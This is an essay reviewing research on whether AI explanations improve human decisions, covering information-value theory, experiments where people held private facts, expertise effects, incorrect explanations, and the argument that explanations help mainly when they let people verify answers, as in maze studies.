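*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal from another without knowing the truth, the new signal can't support better decisions than the original. An ideal reasoner who had the model's input and prediction could calculate *Z* from them, so receiving it adds nothing.

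Explanations could still help people despite the proposition, for the same reason that predictions do. Guo and colleagues show, as a corollary, that a prediction also adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who can see all the model's inputs. But predictions clearly help real people, who can't work out everything that a defendant's record or a hotel review implies.

The two-point gain in the corrupt-field example also comes from a human limitation. An ideal reasoner who could see both fields would know which one the model had relied on, assuming the contents of the fields determine this, but the person needs the explanation to know this. The proposition doesn't apply when the person can't see any of the model's inputs. For example, if a call worker sees only a risk score, an explanation that mentions three earlier reports about the family gives the worker new facts.

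The example also shows why judging an explanation on its own can be misleading. Guo and colleagues define an explanation's independent value as *R*(*Z*) − *R*(∅), the improvement it allows over knowing only how common each outcome is. Someone who knows only that the model used field A can't tell whether the answer is yes or no, so the explanation's independent value could be zero. Yet the same explanation is worth two points to someone who knows that A is corrupt. Guo and colleagues make a similar point about summaries of a model's accuracy, which reveal little about any one case but may help people decide when to rely on their private information.

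### Estimating who knows what

The paper recommends making two calculations before running an experiment on explanations. The theoretic value, *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅), is the most anyone could gain from distinguishing one case from another. The human-complementary value, *R*(*X*) − *R*(*Aᴴ*), is the part of that gain that people's existing decisions, *Aᴴ*, have not already captured. If either is small, even a perfect explanation can improve decisions only a little.

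For fake hotel reviews, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, while highlights and similar reviews alone carried 40% to 50% of it. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted that explanations would fail on beer and book reviews, but they said this after the results were known. The method can't predict every benefit either, since random highlights also raised accuracy on the hotel reviews.

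In a medical example, the researchers considered the decision whether to perform a biopsy based on a chest X-ray. They scored a biopsy as 1 if the disease was present and 0 if not, and no biopsy as 0.5 in either case. The theoretic value was about 0.12, about a quarter of the score available without looking at the patient. None of the four kinds of explanation by itself added much to the information in the human decisions. But the researchers derived those decisions from radiologists' reports with a simple rule, so doctors actually deciding on a biopsy might have known more.

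The paper also offers a test for private information. Researchers estimate how well an ideal reasoner could do with the model's inputs alone, *R*(*X*ₐᵢ), and with those inputs plus people's decisions, *R*(*X*ₐᵢ, *Aᴴ*). If the second estimate is higher, people knew something that the inputs didn't contain. For images and text, though, researchers have to group similar cases to make the estimate, which discards detail. People's decisions might then raise the second estimate because people noticed some of that detail, even if they had no private facts.

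A related analysis of chest X-rays has the same ambiguity. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities* (Guo et al., earlier titled *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-Making*) compared radiologists' written reports with five image models, using blood tests as the ground truth. The reports added information to every model's predictions, and vice versa. The radiologists may have known something about the patients beyond what the images showed, or they may have seen things in the images that the models missed, and an explanation would serve a different purpose in each case.

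An analysis of 5,524 online participants' decisions about deepfake videos suggests that people waste much of the information a model gives them. The model's predictions contained an estimated 65% of the available information useful for the task, while people's own decisions contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30%. They could also have improved by paying more attention to flickering faces, which everyone could see. An explanation that pointed out the flicker would help with this lack of attention without supplying a new fact.

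### When the model has the extra facts

A more accurate model does not necessarily add more to what a person already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of a model's output alone from the value of the output and the person's own information together. Benchmarks measure the value of the output alone, but the combined value matters when a person makes the decision.

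Guo and colleagues tested a version of this idea in the experiment that tested ILIV-SHAP, their explanation based on past outcomes. Each of 421 online participants priced 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with a model's help. Participants saw six features of each house. The researchers disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and a rating of materials and finish, by rescaling their values and labelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One of the two models used all six features, and the other used only the four undisguised ones. The researchers added noise to the six-feature model's data so that both models had an average error of about 14%.

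The researchers estimated that, if people made the best use of the predictions, the six-feature model could reduce their error by 4.61 percentage points and the four-feature model by 2.00. The actual reductions were 6.24 and 5.96 points. They can exceed the estimates because the estimates start from an ideal use of people's first guesses, which is more accurate than the guesses themselves. The six-feature model reduced error more, as expected, but the difference was 0.28 points rather than the predicted 2.61, and the 95% intervals overlapped.

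With the six-feature model, people's error fell by 5.96 points without an explanation, 5.88 with ordinary SHAP and 6.94 with ILIV-SHAP added. With the four-feature model, error fell by only 5.31 points among people who saw ILIV-SHAP. If the groups were about equal in size, error in the other two groups using that model must have fallen by about 6.3 points on average, so ILIV-SHAP may have done harm when the model could add little.

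This experiment tested explanations and had the necessary comparison group, but the model had more information than the people did. Guo and colleagues say future work should examine cases where the person or the model has private information. Several experiments have given people facts that the model lacked, though explanations played little part in them.

### Experiments that gave people extra facts

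In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. Every profile listed eight attributes. Half the workers had a model that used all eight, and the others had one that lacked marital status, the most important attribute. The second group read on screen that marital status was extra information for them. After 20 practice profiles, participants judged 40 more. For each, they gave their own answer and then chose between it and the model's.

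The private fact had no detectable effect on how often people chose the model's answer (*p* = 0.792) or on their overall accuracy. One reason may be that the fact, though important, added little to the information the model already had. The model was 83% accurate on ordinary test data without marital status and 84% accurate with it, presumably because other attributes, such as age and sex, carried much of the same information. With 36 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy was at least three points, so the study could easily have missed such a small effect.

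In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed nine participants how much each attribute had contributed to the model's prediction. Accuracy did not differ significantly among these participants, nine who saw only the prediction, and nine who saw the prediction and the model's confidence (*p* = 0.457). The missing attribute had made no difference in the first experiment, so all 27 people worked with the full model, and nobody in the study had both an explanation and a fact the model lacked.

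Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, identify two main reasons why a team of a person and a model can outperform either alone. The two may have different facts (information asymmetry), or they may differ in what they can do with the facts they have (capability asymmetry). The paper illustrates each in a separate experiment. In the group's house-pricing work, as Holstein and colleagues describe it, participants could see photographs of the houses as well as the usual table of features. A photograph can show a neglected garden or a pleasant view, and people can judge what these are worth without any training. Hemmer and colleagues conclude that designing for such asymmetries is a workable way to achieve complementary performance. They compared what each side knew or could do, so their results don't measure the benefit of explanations.

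Holstein and colleagues tested whether people would make better use of private information if an interface reminded them that they had it. They recruited 664 people, some of them from Facebook groups for home buyers and property investors, to estimate the prices of 24 houses in Ames. Participants learned the true price after each of the first 12 houses but not after the last 12. They saw eight features of each house and a price predicted by a linear regression that lacked three of them: the rating of materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. Removing these features lowered the model's accuracy, presumably the share of price variation it explained, from 80.63% to 69.77%.

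The researchers also chose the houses so that the missing features would have raised the model's predicted price for half of them and lowered it for the rest. This kept people from succeeding with a simple rule such as always guessing above the model's price.

One group got no reminders about the three features the model lacked. A second group was told at the start which features these were, and a third also saw them highlighted for every house. On average, people's estimates for the last 12 houses were $17,841 closer to the true price than the model's.

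| Reminder | How much closer to the true price people were than the model |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| At the start | $15,560 |
| At the start and for every house | $20,226 |

Neither kind of reminder significantly improved accuracy compared with no reminder, and a reminder given only at the start made people with less experience of browsing for homes less accurate. Even without reminders, participants took the bathrooms and the materials rating into account. One person who had no reminders worked out a rule: go above the model's price when the rating was over 6, and below it otherwise. People evidently learned from the first 12 prices what the model was missing, and having only eight features to consider made this easier.

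The accuracy gain fits the idea that private information helps without an explanation, since none of the groups saw one. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the private information, because every participant had it. It also doesn't establish complementary performance, because nobody priced the houses without the model.

### Weighing advice when private facts come and go

Participants in that experiment had the same three extra features for every house. In practice, a person may know something useful about some cases but not others, and should depart from the model only when they do. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) found that people tend not to adapt in this way. They average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using about the same weights whether or not they have valuable private information, which the paper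 calls naïve advice weighting.

A little algebra shows why it works badly. Let *a* be the algorithm's forecast of how many units a shop will sell, and suppose that true demand is *a* + *z*, where *z* is the effect of something only the manager knows. If the manager's own forecast is *a* + *z* + *e*, where *e* is an error, and she gives it a weight of *w*, her final forecast is

*w*(*a* + *z* + *e*) + (1 − *w*)*a* = *a* + *wz* + *we*.

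When she has no private information, *z* is zero and she should set *w* to zero, because her own forecast adds only error. When *z* is large, she should give her own forecast much more weight. A constant *w* is too high when *z* is zero and too low when it is large.

Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units, the manager's own forecasts run 20 units too low, and she gives the two equal weight. In an ordinary week, she averages 80 and 100 to get 90, and the shop sells 100. In a week when she knows about a promotion that will add 40 sales, she averages 120 and 100 to get 110, and the shop sells 140. She would do better in both weeks if she started from the algorithm's 100 and added only the effect of any promotion.

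In an online experiment in which people forecast demand for 20 products, naïve weighting increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, feature transparency (telling people which features the algorithm uses, even if its workings remain hidden) reduced error by 25%. In a third, encouraging people to stop averaging and use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm reduced error by 34%.

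*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends asking people how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for what only they know, and then making that adjustment. The paper proves, for simplified models of forecasting, that this is more accurate than asking people for their own forecasts, because human judgment contains random error.

Of these experiments with private information, the test of feature transparency came closest to showing that people use such information better when they know more about the model. Feature transparency tells the manager that the 100 doesn't already include the promotion. But it describes the algorithm in general rather than explaining a single prediction, and it wouldn't help with the corrupt field, because the person already knows that the model can use both fields. It is easier to provide than an explanation for every case,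 and where the private fact is missing from the model's input, a list of features might give people most of what they need.

The reminders in Holstein and colleagues' experiment also told people which features the model lacked, but didn't detectably improve accuracy. This may be because people there could use the same adjustment rule for every house and had already learned it from feedback, whereas people in Balakrishnan and colleagues' study had to recognise when their information was valuable.

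### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misjudge how much their information overlaps with the model's. A working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight relative to their own information and did not account for the correlation between the two.

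Suppose a radiologist and a model are each right 80% of the time on a question where yes and no are equally likely. If their errors are independent and they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If they agree because both relied entirely on the same shadow in the X-ray, the chance is still only 80%. If an explanation pointed to the shadow, the radiologist could tell that the model's agreement is weak confirmation. This use of explanations seems promising because she only has to recognise her own evidence, but none of these experiments tested it.

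Agarwal and his co-authors concluded that, unless people's mistakes can be corrected, it is usually best to give a case to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reach a similar conclusion about fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They find that people respond too little to AI, mainly because they are overconfident in their own information, and that the best policy is to automate cases where the AI is confident and leave uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's predictions adds negligible benefit to that policy.

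These findings are a serious objection to relying on private information and explanations together. People who overrate what they know will have many false suspicions, and the corrupt-field calculation shows how quickly those cancel the benefit. But the findings depend on how people combine information now. Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced error by changing what people knew about the algorithm and how they used their own information, so at least some of these mistakes can be corrected.

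An experiment could test the role of explanations by adapting the corrupt-field example. Researchers would tell half the participants which entries were corrupt and show half of each group an explanation naming the field behind each prediction. They should also include some false warnings to see whether people become too suspicious. If A were corrupt in 60% of cases and people behaved as in the calculation, the benefit of explanations would differ by six points between informed and uninformed people. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 1,400 independent decisions in each of the four groups. If A were corrupt in 20% of cases, the difference would be two points, and each group would need about 9,000 decisions.

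## Experts, novices and mistaken intuitions

If explanations help by drawing on what people know about a task, people who know more should gain more from them. To test this, researchers can create a difference in knowledge by teaching only some participants, measure it with a test or questionnaire, or assume it based on the task or people's jobs.

Random teaching gives the clearest answer, because the groups should then differ only in what they know. If researchers compare doctors with students instead, the doctors will also be older and more used to taking responsibility for a diagnosis. (The income experiment did the reverse of teaching, since anonymising the features took knowledge away, but it had no group that saw predictions alone.)

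### Reoffending and tree cover

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared a task people thought they knew something about with one they didn't. In the first, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the second, 561 participants predicted whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. The researchers inferred participants' knowledge from the task they were given, after a pilot study in which 83% of participants reported knowing more about reoffending.

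Each person judged 32 cases, some on which the model was confident and some on which it was not. They answered alone, saw the model's prediction, and answered again. A control group saw no explanation, while each of the other groups saw one of four kinds: feature importance, feature contribution (how far each fact pushed the prediction, and in which direction), similar cases, or counterfactuals. Comparing these groups with the control group shows what explanations added on each of the two tasks.

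*Are Explanations Helpful?* evaluates explanations on three criteria: whether they improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognise when it is uncertain, and support calibrated trust, which means relying on the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. On the tree task, many of the explanations met none of these criteria. On the reoffending task, feature contribution met more of them. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust even on that task, although researchers often consider them similar to how people explain decisions to each other. A longer version of the work, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reports three experiments with a simple and a more complex model and finds the same pattern.

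These results support the claim about knowledge, but the two tasks also differed in other ways, including the facts on screen and the model's mistakes. People can also feel informed about crime without being able to predict it well. Unaided participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment were at best about ten points better than chance. Wang and Yin's participants may have had stronger opinions about defendants than about trees, but not much more accurate ones.

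A study can avoid the first problem by keeping the task the same and comparing different people, or the same person on different questions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* did this with language models. It used eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates who had studied mathematics, physics and chemistry but probably could not solve the problems themselves. They rated their familiarity with each problem, then judged whether the AI's answer was correct. Four of the AI's answers were wrong, so accepting more answers indiscriminately could not have raised anyone's accuracy.

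| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accuracy in judging it |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 60.4% |

With 25 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly ten points, so all these benefits are uncertain. The paper calls reasoning traces persuasive but not informative, yet in this table they improved accuracy as much as arguments on both sides did.

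The comparison by familiarity suggests that knowledge affects which explanation is best. Traces and summaries seemed most helpful on problems people found familiar, while arguments for and against helped most when people doubted that they could solve the problem. In that situation, the answers accepted by people who had seen both sides were also the least often wrong. Explanations may therefore also help people who know less. But everyone in the study had some relevant knowledge, because the researchers recruited only people with enough schooling to follow an explanation. They reasoned that anyone else would find all the explanations equally opaque.

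### What people do with what they know

To see how knowledge enters a decision, Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (2023). This is a different team from the one behind the theorems. Half the participants used census data to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half read short biographies and chose among five professions. Most were highly educated and had experience with machine learning, but they were not experts on incomes or biographies.

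Participants first judged 16 cases without the model's help. They then judged the same 16 in a different order, this time with the model's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation was feature-based, with a bar chart of weights for income cases and coloured words for biographies. For the other eight, it was the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The researchers picked ten cases that the model got right and six that it got wrong, to have enough mistakes to study.

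People drew on three kinds of intuition, one of which was about the outcome. For example, a participant who knew that some truck drivers earn a lot dismissed a prediction that contradicted this. People with a strong view about the outcome often paid little attention to the explanation. Those with a weak view studied it closely and tended to accept the prediction if they found nothing wrong or couldn't make sense of the explanation.

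Another intuition was about the features. People asked whether the model had used the right facts and given them sensible weights, but they also combined facts in ways the explanation did not. Some worked out a person's career stage from age, education and occupation. One noticed that the model had picked out "university" in a biography but overlooked "adjunct", a word that suggested to them that the biography's subject was not mainly a professor.

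The third was about the model's limits. Participants distrusted predictions that relied on gender, and some doubted that a model could handle a biography in an unusual format. They were especially suspicious when the model had been wrong about the similar cases shown on screen.

| | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| People shown the prediction and a feature-based explanation | 60.6% | 64.4% |
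| People shown the prediction and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

When the explanations showed similar cases, the teams achieved complementary performance on both tasks. The experiment can't measure explanation benefit, because every prediction came with an explanation, and people may also have improved by judging each case a second time. It can compare the two kinds of explanation, since everyone used both in random order, but Chen, Liao and colleagues treat the figures as exploratory because the sample was small.

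Feature-based explanations seem to have interfered with what people already knew. When the model was wrong about a biography that a person had got right alone, the person's final answer was right 41.2% of the time after a feature-based explanation, compared with 75.0% after seeing similar cases. One participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less". Ten times, people gave up a right answer about a biography after a feature-based explanation. In four of these instances, they followed the model even though they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless.

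Participants did not notice this. Ten preferred similar cases, five had no preference and eleven preferred feature-based explanations, but seven of those eleven had done better with similar cases.

### A warning that needs little knowledge

The study's breakdown of individual decisions suggests that similar cases helped mainly by showing people that the model had misjudged those cases too, rather than by drawing out their knowledge of incomes and professions. Across both tasks, people saw similar cases alongside a wrong prediction 78 times. In 23 of these, the model had also misjudged both similar cases, and people reached the right answer 20 times. In the other 55, they reached it only 14 times, or about 25%, which is hardly better than the 16 out of 78 they got right with feature-based explanations. In the 130 decisions where the model was right, it had never misjudged both similar cases.

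So most of the advantage on the model's mistakes came on decisions with a warning that anyone could recognize. On the income task, someone who knew nothing about incomes would have scored 75.0% on these decisions by reversing the model's answer whenever it had misjudged both similar cases and following it otherwise. The participants scored 71.1%. Chen, Feng and colleagues' theorem allows for this, because the true incomes of similar people are information from outside the model. The numbers are small, and the warning may be less reliable on other data.

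This may also explain why Wang and Yin found no evidence that similar cases improved decisions more than feature-based explanations. As Chen, Liao and colleagues point out, that experiment showed only similar cases that the model had predicted correctly, so participants never saw the wrong predictions that could have warned them.

Chen, Liao and colleagues expected people who knew little about the task to benefit most from such warnings, and looked at the five participants who had done worst alone. Their accuracy rose from 43.8% to 52.5% when they were shown similar cases. But some of the five had presumably done badly alone through bad luck, and would have improved on a second attempt whatever they saw. Copying the model would also have given them a higher accuracy, 62.5%.

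Studies cited in the paper found that people who do better alone also do better with a model's help. This would be expected even without explanations, so it doesn't show that knowledgeable people gain more from explanations. It may matter more whether people's knowledge differs from what the model has learned. In the think-aloud study, the more people's unaided answers had agreed with the model's, the less accurate they tended to be with feature-based explanations (*r* = −0.34 for incomes and −0.41 for biographies). With only 13 people on each task, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

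### When agreement is evidence

Many participants in the think-aloud study looked for something to object to in the explanation and accepted the prediction if they found nothing. This can lead people to mistakenly reject a prediction because the true pattern behind it surprises them, or accept one based on a false pattern that sounds familiar.

People made a mild form of the first mistake even when they and the model had both been right. After seeing feature-based explanations, they abandoned the correct answer 6 out of 95 times, mainly because they disagreed with a detail such as the exact weight of a feature. They never did so after seeing similar cases. In the apartment experiments, the weight for extra bathrooms could easily lead people to make the second mistake.

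An explanation that matches a person's intuition is evidence that the prediction is right only if the intuition is sound and the model's mistakes tend to have odd-looking reasons. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no task and relies on a bad reason in 60% of its wrong predictions and 10% of its right ones. A person accepts a prediction if the reason seems good and reverses it if the reason seems bad.

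| How well the person judges reasons | Chance that an accepted prediction is right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 90% | 84% |
| Incorrectly one time in ten | 89% | 77% |
| Incorrectly half the time | 80% | 50% |
| Always correctly, but bad reasons lie behind 10% of right and wrong predictions alike | 80% | 74% |

Someone who always recognises a bad reason scores four points higher than the model, but someone who misjudges one reason in ten scores three points lower. Most of the model's predictions are right, so even a low rate of false objections spoils many of them. To break even, a person must judge about 94% of reasons correctly. In the last row, even perfect judgment doesn't help find errors, because the model's wrong predictions look no odder than its right ones.

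Intuition can still be useful well below the break-even point. For the person in the second row, the chance that a prediction is right rises from 80% to 89% when the reason seems good. When the reason seems bad, the prediction has about a 45% chance of being wrong, which is too low to justify reversing it but high enough to justify another look. A lender could respond to an odd reason by asking the applicant another question, which would waste some time when the model was right but wouldn't reverse a correct decision.

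*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, an experiment on mushroom picking with 501 participants, fits this account. It tested three kinds of explanation for an image classifier: heat maps, similar examples, and visual concepts detected by the network. Similar examples improved decisions most overall, but the effects varied from one mushroom to another. Explanations seemed particularly effective when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification. A mushroom expert would presumably spot more of those reasons, but would still find none when the explanation for a wrong answer looked sensible.

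### Experts trust what they recognise

Experienced people may be less willing to follow a model. In a study that Chen, Liao and colleagues cite, Cheng and Chouldechova found that less experienced child welfare workers kept closer to an algorithm's risk scores, while senior workers tended to do more screening of their own. This independence improves decisions only if senior workers depart from the scores in the right cases.

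Expertise also changes what people look for in an explanation. *Is Ignorance Bliss* (2023) distinguishes faithful explanations, which reflect what the model did, from aligned ones, which match what a knowledgeable person believes about the task. The researchers expected experts to care more about alignment, because strong prior knowledge might lead them to check an explanation against what they know instead of against the model.

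They tested this on two tasks. One was telling male monarch butterflies from female ones, for which they created the groups of laypeople and experts themselves. The other was diagnosing pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, for which the groups already existed. They also checked people's knowledge and counted them as laypeople only if they had misclassified all four test images. Experts' trust in the model correlated with alignment, and all of these results were statistically significant. Laypeople's trust tended to correlate with faithfulness, but not all of these results were significant.

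Experts' reliance on alignment between an explanation and their own knowledge works well if the explanation is faithful. A radiologist who sees that a model based its diagnosis on the wrong part of an X-ray is right to be suspicious. But if the explanation is unfaithful, a heat map over the correct part of the lung could reassure her even though the model used something else. Her expertise would make the heat map more convincing to her than to a layperson, who would have no particular reason to find it reassuring.

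The study measured trust, however, and trust doesn't always change decisions. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) studied what happens when a model's explanations change after an update. People's stated trust and satisfaction could depend on how consistent the new explanations seemed with their prior knowledge, but the changes in explanations did not affect their tendency to adopt the model's recommendations.

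### Wrong explanations

People's knowledge may matter most when an explanation is wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews three experiments that compared correct and incorrect explanations. Morrison and colleagues asked people to identify birds with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations made them less accurate, and accuracy fell most among non-experts. Cabitza and colleagues found a similar pattern with logic puzzles and inconsistent written explanations.

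These results suggest that knowledge protects people from bad explanations, but they don't show that it helps people gain more from good ones. If an incorrect explanation lowers a novice's score by ten points and an expert's by two, both might still gain nothing from a correct one. Measuring that gain would require a comparison group of experts and novices who saw no explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues found a longer-lasting harm when people classified buildings by architectural style. Incorrect written explanations made people less accurate when they worked with the AI, and also when they later did the task on their own. A wrong explanation can apparently leave people with a mistaken intuition, which they might then use to judge the next explanation.

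Baer and colleagues objected that people in all three studies could see or reason out some of the errors, and that the studies compared correct explanations with clearly wrong ones, whereas real explanations are often partly correct. In their own experiment, 200 people looked at artificial time series, which are graphs of a value changing over time, and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B, a task in which knowledge of the world could not help. The explanation was a highlighted stretch of the graph. Depending on the group, it overlapped the stretch that determined the label by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

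Participants practised on 20 graphs, learning the AI's label after each, and then predicted its labels for 20 more. Those whose explanations were 70% or 55% correct did worse than those whose explanations were fully correct. Performance did not fall further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted the labels much better than chance. Less correct explanations reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

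Some of these participants learned about the model without knowing anything about the task, as Chen, Feng and colleagues' first theorem allows. But this was difficult, and predicting a model's answers is only a step towards knowing when they are wrong. Some people who accurately predicted the labels described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only in the group with fully correct explanations. Without outside knowledge, people who received flawed explanations apparently had little sense of how much those explanations had misled them.

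### Filling the gaps

People can also make mistakes with a correct explanation by reading into it something it doesn't contain. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw three kinds of explanation for an applicant's score: the contribution of each feature, a counterfactual, and a curve showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

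Participants generally answered correctly when the explanation contained the information they needed. When it didn't, they often failed to notice and made up a plausible answer from their own assumptions. For example, some treated the shape of a curve as evidence of how important the feature was. A similar mistake is to assume that increasing a feature that counted against an applicant would help. If the feature were the number of recent loan applications, increasing it could hurt the applicant's chances.

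These assumptions concern how explanations work, so an expert on lending could still get them wrong. People with technical training can too. Xuan and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues that found widespread misuse of explanation tools among data scientists. Most people in the think-aloud study had experience with machine learning, but feature-based explanations still led them to accept wrong predictions.

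Giving the interviewees more explanations, through a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot, did not reliably correct their mistakes. People who already believed they had an answer had no obvious reason to revise it. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first tells people why the explanation they are looking at can't support their conclusion, and then offers one that can answer their question. In an online study with 316 participants, the chatbot made people significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions, for both feature contributions and curves. The study tested only how well they understood the explanations, so it is unclear whether they would have made better decisions about the applicants.

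## Explanations that let people check the answer

Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that taught people which conclusions an explanation could support. Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, understanding an explanation matters less than being able to use it to check the answer. They argue that explanations produce complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer with less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Most explanations describe how a model reached its answer, and a person can fully understand that description without finding out whether the answer is right.

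The idea has a precedent in research on human groups. The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis found that a group working on mathematical problems needed only one member who had the right answer and could demonstrate it to the others. The others had to know enough to recognise the solution, even if they couldn't have found it themselves. In Fok and Weld's account, the model can take the place of the member who has the answer.

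### A path through a maze

Suppose a model predicts that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, people can only trust the prediction or solve the maze themselves, in which case the model has saved them no work. If the model also marks a path, they can follow it and check whether it crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld compare the path through a maze to what computer scientists call a certificate. For example, suppose the points of a network must be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. Every known method of finding such a colouring can take exponentially long as the network grows, but anyone can check a proposed colouring (the certificate) by looking once at each link. Three-colouring is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest of the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Mazes are much easier, since a computer can solve one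 by visiting each cell at most once, but a person looking at a grid of 2,500 cells can still check a path far more quickly than find one.

This check is one-sided. A valid path proves that there is a way through, whereas a path that crosses a wall proves only that this particular path fails. And if the model says that there is no way through, it has no path to show. (It could instead trace an unbroken wall that cuts the entrance off from the exit.)

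A harder variant has three exits, and the person must say which is nearest. A valid path to the model's chosen exit doesn't rule out that another exit is closer. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing only that path would not produce complementary performance, but that showing the shortest valid path to each of the three exits would.

The second conjecture is less secure than it looks. If the three marked paths are 40, 55 and 60 steps long, anyone can confirm that they are valid and that the first is the shortest of the three. But nobody can tell from the display whether the model missed a 35-step route to the second exit. People would have to trust the model on the hard part of the problem, which is finding the shortest path to each exit.

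### What a perfect check is worth

Fok and Weld give an example in which a very poor model helps. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. The model is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them see perfectly whether its answer is correct. They accept the right answers and otherwise classify the image themselves. If *m* is the model's accuracy and *h* the person's, then

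accuracy with a perfect check = *m* + (1 − *m*)*h*.

This gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% for Avery and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% for Blake. The formula holds only if people are as accurate on the images the model gets wrong as on the rest. If the model were right only about images that Avery already recognised, Avery would stay at 80%.

The example is also an objection to a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Avery and Blake both do this almost perfectly, yet their accuracy differs by 27 points. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether people follow the model when they have good reason to expect it to outperform them.

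When a model is usually wrong, even a slightly imperfect check can do harm. If Avery mistook one in 36 of the model's wrong answers for a right one, the two-point gain would disappear. Blake has more to gain from the model and could mistake one in nine without ending up worse off.

### Twenty-nine study settings

To support their thesis, Fok and Weld compiled a table of 29 settings from published experiments. In 21 of them, the explanations did not allow verification and the teams did not achieve complementary performance. The explanations allowed verification and the teams achieved complementary performance in five settings, which covered trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two kinds of multiple-choice test with interactive explanations. The other three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, are ambiguous because teams also beat both the person and the model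 when they saw only predictions and confidence.

This is a striking pattern, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were public. Some of their decisions would have been hard to predict from the task. Two settings used written rationales for multiple-choice questions on long texts. In one, the rationales were interactive and the teams succeeded; in the other, they weren't interactive and the teams failed. Fok and Weld counted only the first as allowing verification. Interactivity may well have made checking possible, but someone who didn't know the results might have classified the two alike. They also counted the arguments in Bansal and colleagues' logic task as unverifiable, although a careful reader can follow an argument step by step.

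The theory also risks being circular, and Fok and Weld concede that it may appear self-evident. If "verifiable" means that people can tell from the explanation whether the answer is right, better decisions follow almost by definition. A fair test would measure verifiability first. One group could judge proposed answers with the help of explanations while another solved the same problems alone, and researchers could score each explanation by the difference in time and errors. They could then check whether the scores predicted which explanations helped a new group of people.

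### The cost of checking

The maze entry in the table comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which suggests that over-reliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and with many explanations, checking takes about as much work as doing the task. For example, adding up a model's calorie estimates for each ingredient of a meal is hardly easier than estimating the whole meal.

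They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which was valid when the suggestion was right and went through a wall when it was wrong. In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggestion and half also saw the path. People with easy and medium mazes solved 30, six with wrong suggestions, and people with hard mazes solved 15.

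| Maze | Reduction in over-reliance from the highlighted path | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

If the estimates are in log-odds, as they appear to be, the path lowered people's odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a hard maze by a factor of nearly six. An exploratory analysis found that the path also raised accuracy in hard mazes, so the explanation did help. It is less certain that paths help more in harder mazes, because the three intervals overlap a good deal. The study also had no group that solved the test mazes without the AI, so it can't directly show the complementary performance that Fok and Weld credit it with.

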